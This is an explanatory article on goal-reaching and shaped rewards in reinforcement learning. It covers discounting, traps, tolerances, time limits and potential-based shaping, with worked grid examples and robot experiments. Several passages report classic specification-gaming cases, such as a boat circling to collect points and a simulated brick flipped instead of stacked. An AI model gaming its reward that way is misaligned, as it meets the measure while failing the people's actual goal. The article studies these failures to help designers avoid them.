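# Goal-reaching rewards in reinforcement learning: rewarding only success when the environment is poorly understood

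## Reinforcement learning and the reward for reaching a goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. A designer decides what earns reward, but the agent must discover for itself which actions lead to it, and the reward often comes long after those actions. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as reinforcement learning's two most distinctive features.

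A goal-reaching reward, or goal reward, is one of the simplest rewards a designer can choose. The designer picks the states that count as success and rewards the agent only for reaching one of them. This is attractive when the environment is poorly understood, because people can often tell when a task is done even if they can't say how to do it. The drawback is that an agent that has not yet succeeded gets no sign of whether it is getting closer.

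### States, actions and values on a small grid

A robot moves on a floor of sixteen squares, four by four. It starts in the bottom left corner, and the exit is in the top right corner, six moves away. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, here the square it stands on. Its *actions* are the moves north, south, east and west. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next after an action. On a dry floor, each move takes the robot one square in the chosen direction, except that a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. On a slippery floor, a move might succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the robot in place.

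The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. One attempt at the task, from the start to the exit, is an *episode*.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of taking each action in each state. "Go in a random direction" and "go east as far as the wall, then north" are both policies.

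The *return* is the total reward of an episode, usually discounted. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards after each move, the discounted return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. Suppose the robot receives 1 on entering the exit and 0 for every other move, with γ = 0.9. A run of six moves then has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a run of twenty moves has a return of about 0.14. Without the discount both runs would have a return of 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter one.

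The *value function* is the expected return from each state under a given policy. (A second version gives the expected return from a state and a first action.) For a robot that always takes a shortest route across the dry floor, the values are these:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | exit |
| Third row | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
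| Second row | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Bottom row | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Every reward before the exit is zero, but the values rise steadily towards it. A robot that had this table and knew where each move led could get out by always stepping to a neighbour with a higher value. The robot does not start with the table, so it has to estimate the values from experience. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe ways to do this in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. One is to average the returns that have followed each visit to a state. Another uses the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With this second method, the first success raises the estimate for the square next to the exit, a later visit to that square raises the estimate for the square before it, and the values spread backwards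 towards the start. If all the estimates begin at zero, they stay at zero until the robot first reaches the exit.

### The goal reward and a dense alternative

In general form, the goal reward is

r = 1 if the new state lies in the goal set, and r = 0 otherwise.

The *goal set* is the set of states that count as success. It may contain one state, such as the exit square, or many, such as every chess position in which the opponent is in checkmate. Current research uses the definition unchanged. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which studies simulated robot arms, the basic reward is one for moving into a goal state and zero for every other transition. Other papers vary the formula, for instance by giving the agent a reward of −1 for each step until it succeeds, and these variants do not all reward the same behaviour.

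To put the formula to work, the designer needs a *success test*, meaning some rule, sensor or program that decides whether the agent has reached the goal. On the grid this is trivial. A robot arm pushing a box, on the other hand, will never leave it on exactly the target point, so designers allow a margin. Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, give the usual test as

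‖φ(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε

where g is the target, φ(s′) is the part of the new state that matters (here the position of the box), and ε is the error the designer will accept.

The obvious alternative on the grid is to pay the robot, after each move, the negative of its distance from the exit, counted in squares. Take a run of eight moves in which the robot wrongly turns back west on the third:

| Move | 1 north | 2 east | 3 west | 4 east | 5 east | 6 north | 7 north | 8 east |
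|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance reward | −5 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The distance reward drops as soon as the robot turns back. Under the goal reward, the only effect of the mistake is that the final 1 comes two moves later, so the agent has to compare whole runs to detect it.

Researchers call a reward *sparse* if it rarely differs from one step to the next, and *dense* if it varies from step to step, giving frequent feedback. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) measures sparsity by the share of all possible transitions that give more than the base reward, which is usually zero. The grid has fifteen squares besides the exit, with four moves from each, and two of those sixty moves lead into the exit, so the goal reward has a density of one in thirty. On a floor of a hundred squares by a hundred, only two of nearly forty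 thousand moves would lead into the exit. The definition sets no threshold below which a reward counts as sparse, and the paper warns that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is.

Designing a dense reward for a real task takes more work than counting squares. In one set of kitchen tasks, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* compares the goal reward with a dense reward that adds the negative distance from the gripper to an object's handle and the negative distance from the object to its target position. Someone had to decide that the gripper should approach the handle first. The program that computes the reward also needs information about the task that the agent does not otherwise have.

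### Rewarding what, and leaving out how

Sutton and Barto give a general rule for reinforcement learning that bears on the choice between these rewards. They write that the reward is the designer's way of communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning the game, not for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Both usually help a player win, but the agent maximises reward, so if captures are rewarded, it may find a way to keep capturing pieces while losing the game.

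A designer who knows something about good play can still use that knowledge under this rule. Sutton and Barto advise putting it in the agent's initial policy or value function instead of the reward. On the grid, a designer who believes that squares nearer the exit are better could enter that belief as a first guess at the value table. Experience can correct a wrong guess, because the values are only estimates of future reward, but it cannot correct the reward in the same way, because the reward defines the task.

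A goal reward clearly follows the rule, but so can a dense reward. Sutton and Barto also describe a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical, with a reward at every moment equal to the rate of production. This reward doesn't specify a method, because production is itself what the operator wants. Their pick-and-place robot receives a reward of 1 for each object it places and a small penalty for jerky movement, which is appropriate if smooth movement is part of the aim. The distance reward on the grid is different because the designer rewards nearness to the exit only in the belief that it leads to getting out, which is a belief about the environment.

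### The designer's ignorance and the learner's

The designer may not know how the environment responds to actions. On the grid, the floor might be slippery, or inner walls might make the square that looks nearest to the goal a dead end. The designer can use the same goal reward in all these cases, although the value function changes. If each move fails one time in five, the value of the starting square falls from 0.59 to about 0.51, and inner walls could change every value in the table. A designer who instead rewards closeness to the goal has to be right about where the walls are.

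In a task from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a robot arm has to hit a puck so that it slides along a slippery table and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. A designer can write the success test using only the puck's position and a tolerance, without knowing the friction, the puck's weight or how the gripper strikes it, all of which they would need to predict the right stroke.

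The learner's ignorance is separate from the designer's. In the usual formal statement, given in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, the agent at first knows only the possible states and actions, not the transition probabilities or the reward function. This can be true even when the designer knows everything. The programmer who built a simulator can look up every transition in the code, but an agent placed in that simulator still starts without knowing them. Knowing the transitions is also not enough to know how to act. Sutton and Barto point out that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

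A goal reward requires less knowledge from the designer but leaves more for the learner to discover, and most research on goal rewards deals with one side or the other of this trade-off. *GCHR* (2025), a paper on learning to reach many different goals, describes the 0-or-1 reward as attractive because it needs no task-specific distance measure and no hand-made reward for intermediate steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an earlier project that needed a cost function with five carefully weighted terms to train a policy to stack one brick on another. Designing such a function takes both knowledge of the task and expertise in reinforcement learning, and they add that this approach does not work where nobody knows what good behaviour would look like.

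Rewarding only success slows learning. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the binary reward extremely sparse and inefficient to learn from, since the agent gets nothing between the start and the goal. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. They used the same algorithm and parameters throughout, with thirty runs for each reward. One reward was the negative distance to the target, with 1 for being inside it; another was 1 inside the target and 0 everywhere else. The agents learned quickly with the distance reward and somewhat more slowly with the 0-or-1 reward, which the researchers rated as the easier of the two to specify. However, the distance reward did not produce the best final policies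 in that study.

How much slower the learning is depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds when training starts. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a thousand steps of training on a 0-or-1 reward raised a video model's success rate on mazes from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent. On a harder puzzle, the same amount of training only moved it from 2.4 to about 2.5 per cent.

An agent can learn what a state is worth only by reaching it, so it has to *explore* by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. It also has to *exploit* what it has found to work, and Sutton and Barto stress that an agent that does only one of the two will fail. Under a goal reward, the agent has nothing to exploit until it first succeeds. This hardly matters on the dry sixteen-square floor, where a robot starting in the corner opposite the exit and moving at random finds the exit after about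 59 moves on average. From the same starting corner on the hundred-by-hundred floor, it would need more than a hundred thousand.

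## What different goal rewards ask for

A designer who rewards only success still has to choose the form of the reward. The agent can receive a reward once, on arrival, or on every step it spends at the goal, or it can receive a penalty on every step until it arrives. The designer also chooses whether a late success counts for less than an early one. On the dry sixteen-square floor, most of these choices favour the same shortest routes, because nothing there can stop the robot from getting out. They favour different behaviour when the agent can fail permanently, or when it can reach the goal but has trouble staying there.

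### Four objectives

Let T be the number of the move on which the agent first enters the goal set. If it never does, T is infinite.

With a discounted reward of 1 on arrival, the return is γ^(T−1), which is 0.9⁵ for the six-move run on the grid. Multiplying every return by γ does not change which policy is best, so we can simply say that the agent maximises E[γ^T], the average of γ^T over all the ways an episode may turn out. A run that never arrives counts as 0 in this average. If a power cut stopped the episode with probability 1 − γ on each move, E[γ^T] would be the probability that the agent reaches the goal before the power fails.

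Another common reward is −1 for every step until arrival, which Vasan and colleagues call the minimum-time formulation. *DISCOVER* (2025), a method that picks practice goals for an agent with one distant target, uses a version of it. If each of the T moves costs 1, the discounted return is

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

With a penalty of 1 per step, a run that reaches the goal after T steps has a return of −(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)). Multiplying the sum in brackets by 1 − γ cancels everything except 1 − γ^T, so the return equals −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). A run that never reaches the goal has a return of −1/(1 − γ), which is the same formula with γ^T = 0. The average return is therefore −(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ), which rises exactly when E[γ^T] rises. So the step penalty and the reward on arrival rank all policies in the same order. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) explains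 that an agent may still learn far faster from one than from the other. The derivation assumes that only reaching the goal ends an episode.

A reward of 1 for every step at the goal gives the same order again if the agent arrives and stays for ever, since the return is then γ^(T−1)/(1 − γ), but a different order if the agent can't stay. Suppose one policy reaches the goal on its fifth move but is going too fast to stop, and never returns, while another arrives on the twentieth move and stays. With γ = 0.99 and the arrival reward again discounted by γ^T, a single reward on arrival gives the first policy the higher return, 0.951 against 0.818. Rewarding every step at the goal raises the second policy's return to 81.8 and leaves the first's at 0.951, so the second now ranks higher.

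Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, use this per-step objective, which they describe as "maximizing the time spent at the goal". In their robot experiments, however, they counted an episode as a success if the agent came close enough to the goal at least once. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two measures as "goal occupancy" and "success rate", and notes that an algorithm may aim at either. Its method estimates the probability that the agent has not reached the goal after t steps, which is enough to calculate E[γ^T] but does not cover what happens after arrival.

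The remaining objective gives the agent a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, with no discount (γ = 1). The return is then 1 if a run succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the probability of success from there. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a training rule based on this fact. The rule multiplies the probability of each action by the chance of success after that action, then divides by the overall chance of success. If an agent chooses an action half the time, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time after it but 40 per cent of the time overall, the new policy chooses that action 75 per cent of the time.

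*Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. The operator wants the plan most likely to work. It would be difficult to set a penalty for each insertion of a control rod, and especially for a failed shutdown. A reward of 1 for a successful shutdown makes both penalties unnecessary.

The drawback is that this reward does not penalise delay. A plan that inserts and raises the control rods a thousand times before finishing the job scores as well as one that finishes directly. On the dry grid, all fifteen squares would have a value of 1, so a robot that stepped to any neighbour with the highest value could walk in circles forever. Kolobov and colleagues show that the Bellman equation has several solutions in such problems, so standard planning methods can return a wrong one.

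### A safe route and a risky one

Suppose a robot can take a safe route of 20 steps or a risky one of 10. The risky route succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the robot falls into a trap on step 5 and never gets out.

| Reward | Safe route | Risky route | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.814 | safe |
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.539 | risky |
| 1 on arrival, no discount | 1 | 0.9 | safe |
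| −1 per step, γ = 0.99, charge continues in the trap | −18.2 | −18.6 | safe |
| −1 per step, γ = 0.95, charge continues in the trap | −12.8 | −9.2 | risky |
| −1 per step, no discount, charge continues in the trap | −20 | −∞ | safe |
| −1 per step, no discount, trap ends the episode | −20 | −9.5 | risky |

In the first two rows, the discount factor determines which route the agent prefers. The safe route takes ten more steps, and at γ = 0.99 the imaginary power cut has a 9.6 per cent chance of striking during them, slightly less than the 10 per cent chance of falling into the trap. At γ = 0.95 it has a 40 per cent chance. The preference switches at a γ of about 0.9895. Few designers would expect the third decimal place of a discount factor to determine whether a robot risks falling into a trap. Many treat γ as a setting to adjust until training works, but Liu and colleagues are right to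 call it part of the problem description.

In the last row, the episode can also end in the trap. The risky route now takes 10 steps nine times out of ten and 5 steps the rest of the time, so falling into the trap gives a higher return than succeeding. A policy that walked straight into the trap would get −5, which is better than either route. Discounting at γ = 0.99 doesn't help, because the risky route still returns −9.1, compared with −18.2 for the other route.

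Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy if episodes end in terminal states. Switching from a reward for reaching the goal to a penalty for each step adds such a constant. A reward that is the same on every step also gives the agent no reason to prefer reaching the goal to ending the episode another way.

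A designer can correct the problem with the per-step penalty by adding a separate penalty for falling into the trap, which in this example must exceed 105. That threshold depends on the lengths of both routes and the probability of falling, which a designer doesn't know when the environment is poorly understood. The reward of 1 on arrival needs no such correction, because the agent gets 0 for falling into a trap whether or not the fall ends the episode.

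### Traps and discounting

Sven Koenig and Yaxin Liu analysed this kind of choice in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2000) and *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2002). Their examples of traps are staircases for indoor robots and steep slopes for outdoor ones, and they assume that reaching the goal matters more than saving time. They prove that an undiscounted penalty per step always leads to a plan that is certain to reach the goal, if one exists. With discounting, neither the penalty nor a reward on arrival guarantees this. The guarantee also requires the penalty to continue inside the trap, as it does in the sixth row of the table but not in the seventh.

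Koenig and Liu attribute the failure to the shape of γ^T, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. At γ = 0.95, arriving in exactly 20 steps is worth 0.358, while an even chance of 10 or 30 steps is worth 0.407. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, even though the average journey is the same length. In economic terms, it has a convex exponential utility function, which makes it optimistic when the outcome is uncertain. A trap is an endless delay, and under discounting even an endless delay lowers the value by only a limited amount. With γ closer to 1, the agent accepts only smaller risks. At γ = 0.99 it turns down the 10 per cent risk of falling, but it would still accept a 1 per cent risk to save the same ten steps.

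A lower discount factor can make an agent more cautious. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) computed the best routes on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent over a cliff. A fall brings a large negative reward and returns the agent to the start. With a lower discount factor, the best route kept further from the edge, because discounting shrank the distant goal reward more than the nearby penalty. Whether discounting favours caution therefore depends on whether the designer penalises failure.

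Discounting can even lead an agent to give up on a goal that it could reach safely, if some steps cost more than others. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) give an example with a row of six states numbered 0 to 5, where 5 is the goal and a step from state x costs x + 1. Walking from 0 to 5 costs 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the walk costs 11.4 and staying for ever costs only 10, so the best policy is to stay at 0. This can't happen when every step costs the same, because reaching the goal at any time then has a lower total cost than never reaching it. Georgiev and colleagues recommend measuring real costs, such as time or energy, and ending the sum at the goal instead of discounting it.

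Without a discount, policies can't be compared by average cost when none is completely safe, because each has some chance of an infinite cost and therefore an infinite average. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) offers two solutions. The first sets a finite penalty for failure and lets the agent accept it and give up once the expected cost of continuing reaches that penalty. This suits a traveller who may miss a concert and lose the price of the ticket. The second suits climbers on Everest, where failure means death. It first maximises the probability of reaching the summit, then chooses the policy with the lowest cost among those that achieve that maximum. The two methods agree if the penalty is high enough, but the second is easier to specify because the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty.

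### Tolerance and time limits

The success test also affects what the agent has to do. In a continuous space, a policy with some randomness would usually have zero probability of success without a tolerance ε around the target. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) notes that every value would then be zero, and the agent would have nothing to learn from. The test that *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses for robot manipulation requires the designer to choose both ε and a way of measuring distance.

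A wide tolerance makes success easier to find but gives the agent no reason to go past the edge of the accepted region. A narrow one can make success very rare. Halving the tolerance ε cuts the volume of the accepted region to an eighth in three dimensions and to a sixty-fourth in six. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) finds that, in the setting it analyses, the need to overlap a target slows learning, but receiving the reward mostly at the end of an episode does not. Small differences in where training begins can lengthen training exponentially, and the effect gets worse as the number of spatial dimensions grows. This suggests that a designer who wants faster learning should consider the size of the target before shortening the wait for the reward.

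Time limits can change the task too. If an undiscounted episode ends after H steps, the expected return from a reward of 1 on arrival is the probability of arriving by step H. With a limit of 15 steps, the safe route in the example scores 0 and the risky one 0.9. With a reward of −1 per step, the limit determines the penalty for failure. If a trapped robot receives −1 per step until step 100, the risky route averages −19, slightly better than the safe route's −20. With a limit of 200 steps, the risky route averages −29, so the safe route is better.

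Vasan and colleagues avoid this by letting only the goal end an episode. When time runs out, they move the robot to a new starting position, keep the same target and continue counting steps, with an added penalty for the time the reset takes. An agent that times out three times at 100 steps, loses 20 for each reset and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385. They can therefore change the time limit without changing where an episode ends. The method treats failure as a delay, which is reasonable for a laboratory arm. If a fall in the earlier example only sent the robot back to the start with a 20-step delay, the risky route would take 12.8 steps on average and would be the better choice. A robot trained this way would learn to take that route even if a real fall would destroy it.

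### Three rewards compared on a reaching arm

In 2024, Vasan and colleagues compared the minimum-time reward with the distance and 0-or-1 rewards on the two-joint arm. In the distance and 0-or-1 versions, every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the arm received 1 for each step inside the target, which rewarded staying there. In the minimum-time version, it received −1 per step until its fingertip was in the target and almost at rest. They tested all three with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, on an easy task with a large target and a hard one with a small target.

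The minimum-time agents learned most slowly, and their progress varied most from run to run, but their final policies were the best. The researchers tested all ninety trained policies over 500 long episodes. The minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy task and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer. They also scored as well on the distance reward as the agents trained on it in the easy task, and better in the hard one. Agents trained on the other two rewards did badly at the minimum-time task because they had trouble coming to rest at the target.

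All three rewards favour reaching the target quickly, but only the distance and 0-or-1 rewards also favour staying there. The minimum-time policies were nevertheless better at both, so the gap probably has more to do with what the algorithm learned than with which behaviour the rewards favoured. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the minimum-time version also had a different rule for ending episodes and a success test that required the arm to stop. Either could have produced part of the advantage.

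The researchers also looked for an early sign of whether an agent would learn at all. On two tasks, the reaching arm and a cup that has to catch a ball, they let the untrained policy move randomly for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal, then repeated the count with different time limits. Short limits gave the agent too little time to reach the goal, while long ones could leave it stuck in unhelpful states. Agents learned better with the time limits under which the untrained policy reached the goal more often.

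From these results they chose a working threshold of ten hits in 20,000 steps. Their algorithm learns from random batches of 256 past steps, drawn from a store of 100,000. At the threshold, the store would hold about fifty successes, and roughly one batch in eight would contain one. They then used the threshold to set time limits for four real robots, which learned from camera images and began with no training:

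| Robot and target | Success test | Time limit | Average hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, bean bag on a table | Bag covers more than 12% of the image | 3, 6 or 30 seconds tried | 12.6, 13.0 and 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm, red blob on a screen | Blob covers more than 1.5% of the image | 6 seconds | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create mobile robot, green sticky note | Note covers at least 20% of the image | 15 seconds | 18.8 | 100,000 |
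| Vector mobile robot, its charger | Charger symbol centred, about 25% of the image | 30 seconds | 11.0 | 160,000 |

All four robots learned their tasks, with five runs on each. The Vector needed the most experience, about four and a half hours. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were slightly faster than policies trained on a dense reward and stayed on target longer, but the advantage was much smaller than in simulation. This is encouraging for a designer who can write a success test and little else, since counting hits takes at most about half an hour of robot time. But the researchers chose time limits they expected to work, so the robot trials provide little evidence about what happens below ten hits. The figure of ten also depends on the sizes of the batch and the store.

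Later work supports the finding about learning speed more clearly than the one about final quality. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With a reward of −1 per step and 100 on arrival, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward but performed equally well by the end of training. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, sometimes failed at simulated manipulation tasks with a sparse reward even when it learned them well from dense rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 at all other times. The paper explains that the agent must first complete the task by chance, which is consistent with the importance of early hits.

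Zhou and colleagues provide more direct support on time limits. They trained agents to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which requires rocking back and forth to build up speed. They made the valley deeper than usual on one side, gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and sent the car back to the start at random moments. Moderately frequent resets led to more successes and faster learning, but very frequent ones left the car too little time to build up speed. When the reward was instead −1 per step, resets made little difference because the agent got a useful signal even from failed runs. In the ordinary valley, where the car reliably finds the goal without resets, they didn't help under either reward.

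## Why shaped rewards fail when the environment is unknown

When learning from a goal reward alone is too slow, designers often keep it and add smaller rewards for progress, such as approaching the goal or touching the object that the robot has to move. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. The designer means the extra rewards as hints, but the agent maximises its total reward. If an extra reward is large enough, the agent can get more by collecting it forever than by finishing the task.

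### A bonus for getting closer

Take a goal that is ten steps away and worth 1. Each step that brings the agent nearer earns a bonus of 0.1, and stepping away costs nothing. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal gets

0.1 × (1 + γ + … + γ⁹) + γ⁹ ≈ 0.96 + 0.91 = 1.87,

and the episode ends. An agent that steps forward, steps back and repeats this for ever collects the bonus on every other move:

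0.1 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 5.03.

The best policy is to walk nine steps and then go back and forth next to the goal, which earns about 5.41. From the square next to the goal, entering the goal is worth 1.1 and turning back is worth 4.97, so the designer would have to raise the goal reward to nearly 4.9 before the agent would go in.

At γ = 0.9 the fault disappears, because walking to the goal gives a return of 1.04 and going back and forth gives only 0.53. A designer could test this reward at γ = 0.9, see the agent succeed, and later bring the fault back by raising the discount factor. Subtracting 0.1 for each step away also works here, since it reduces the loop's return to about 0.05. But the designer has to foresee or observe the loop before adding the penalty.

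### A bicycle, a boat and a brick

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not punished on the rest.

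OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

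In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the boat as a case of badly designed shaping. However, OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score rather than inventing the targets as hints. They assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. An existing dense measure can therefore fail in the same way as a badly designed bonus. If the reward had been 1 for crossing the finishing line and 0 for everything else, circling in the lagoon would have earned nothing.

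Shaped rewards can also fail without a loop, as in the brick-stacking project mentioned earlier. A robot arm had to put a red brick on top of a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues recount, the agent received a reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. The agent flipped the red brick upside down, which raised its bottom face, instead of lifting it onto the blue one. The reward would have worked if bricks always stayed upright, but that assumption about the environment was wrong. A fuller description of stacking would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the two bricks to line up. A goal reward with a careless success test could fail in the same way.

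Even a short reward formula can produce behavior its designer didn't intend. In Isaac Lab's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot-training software, wheeled robots have to drive in a commanded direction. The reward is a robot's forward speed multiplied by a measure of how well it faces that direction. When the command pointed behind them, the robots learned to drive in reverse, because both factors were then negative and their product was positive. The tutorial adds that this behavior might be acceptable.

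### Distance rewards and dead ends

A reward for being close to the goal, rather than for moving closer, can trap an agent behind an obstacle. For example, a robot on a grid might receive a reward after every move equal to the negative of its distance from the exit. It is in a dead end two squares from the exit, with a wall in between. The shortest way around takes twelve moves, and the robot's distance from the exit rises to seven before it falls.

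At γ = 0.99, staying in the dead end for ever returns −200 and going round returns −44. The best policy is therefore to leave, but each of the first five moves makes the reward worse, and an agent that has never reached the exit has no evidence that the detour will increase its return. At γ = 0.9, staying returns −20 and going round returns −30, so the best policy is to stay. A goal reward ranks the two correctly at either discount factor, because staying returns 0 and leaving returns a positive amount.

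Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, tested a distance-based reward under which nothing could score higher than success. They scored only the end of each episode, giving 1 for finishing inside the target radius and the negative of the distance to the target otherwise. In all five runs in a two-dimensional maze, agents trained on this reward with PPO failed to reach the goal and settled in a corridor at the top of the maze. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that distance-based rewards failed in their hindsight replay experiments.

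Trott and colleagues also tried methods designed for sparse rewards, but these rarely found the goal, so the shaped reward's failure does not show that a plain goal reward would have solved the maze. Their own method runs two attempts from the same start and treats each one's end point as a place for the other to avoid. The agent always learns from the attempt that ended further from the goal. It learns from the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal or the two ended near each other. This stopped the agent from settling in dead ends, and the agent found the goal in every run. Once the agent succeeds reliably, the shaped reward becomes the ordinary goal reward.

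### Shaping that keeps the best policies

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are always safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state. On each move from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping provably never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses, except that in tasks that end, every final state must have a potential of zero.

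The proof needs only a sum. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on the first move and loses it again on the second. The same happens with every later state, and the sum collapses, or *telescopes*, to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run ends, Φ(s_T) is zero. If it never ends, the first term, γ^T Φ(s_T), shrinks towards zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies' order stays the same. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies therefore also stay nearly optimal.

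In the ten-step example, the designer could set the potential to −0.1 times the distance from the goal. The starting state then has a potential of −1, and every run gains exactly 1:

| Reward, with γ = 0.99 | Walking to the goal | Back and forth for ever | Advantage of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward alone | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Goal reward plus 0.1 per step nearer | 1.87 | 5.03 | −3.16 |
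| Goal reward plus potential-based shaping | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The agent still gets a signal on every move, since the first step forward earns about 0.11 and stepping back again costs 0.09.

The rule that final states must have zero potential matters in practice. Suppose a pit next to the exit ends the episode, and the designer gives it a potential of 0.9 because it is close to the exit. An agent that falls in keeps the 0.9 because no later move cancels it, so falling in becomes almost as good as succeeding. Müller and Kudenko point out that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short.

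A telescoping reward is also no substitute for the goal reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues consider rewarding a driverless car at each step for the share of the route it has just covered. The car can't gain reward by driving in circles, and a complete trip gives a total reward of exactly 1. But a car that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, even though the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

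Ng and colleagues also proved a converse to the theorem. For any other kind of added reward, there is some environment in which it leads to a worse policy, so a designer cannot rule this out without assuming more about the environment.

Suppose two routes lead from a junction to a goal worth 1, without discounting, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.2 to the last step of the northern route. If both routes are safe, the bonus is harmless. But if the northern route has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a trap before the last step, and the southern route always succeeds, the bonus raises the northern route's expected return from 0.9 to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. This is more than the southern route's return of 1, so the agent takes the riskier route. Potential-based shaping could not favour one route in this way, because the total it adds depends only on where a run starts and ends.

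A designer who knows the transition probabilities can check whether a shaping bonus is safe, and so can use some bonuses that lack the potential-based form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. But a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell which of these other bonuses are safe there. The telescoping argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment.

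### A potential as a first guess

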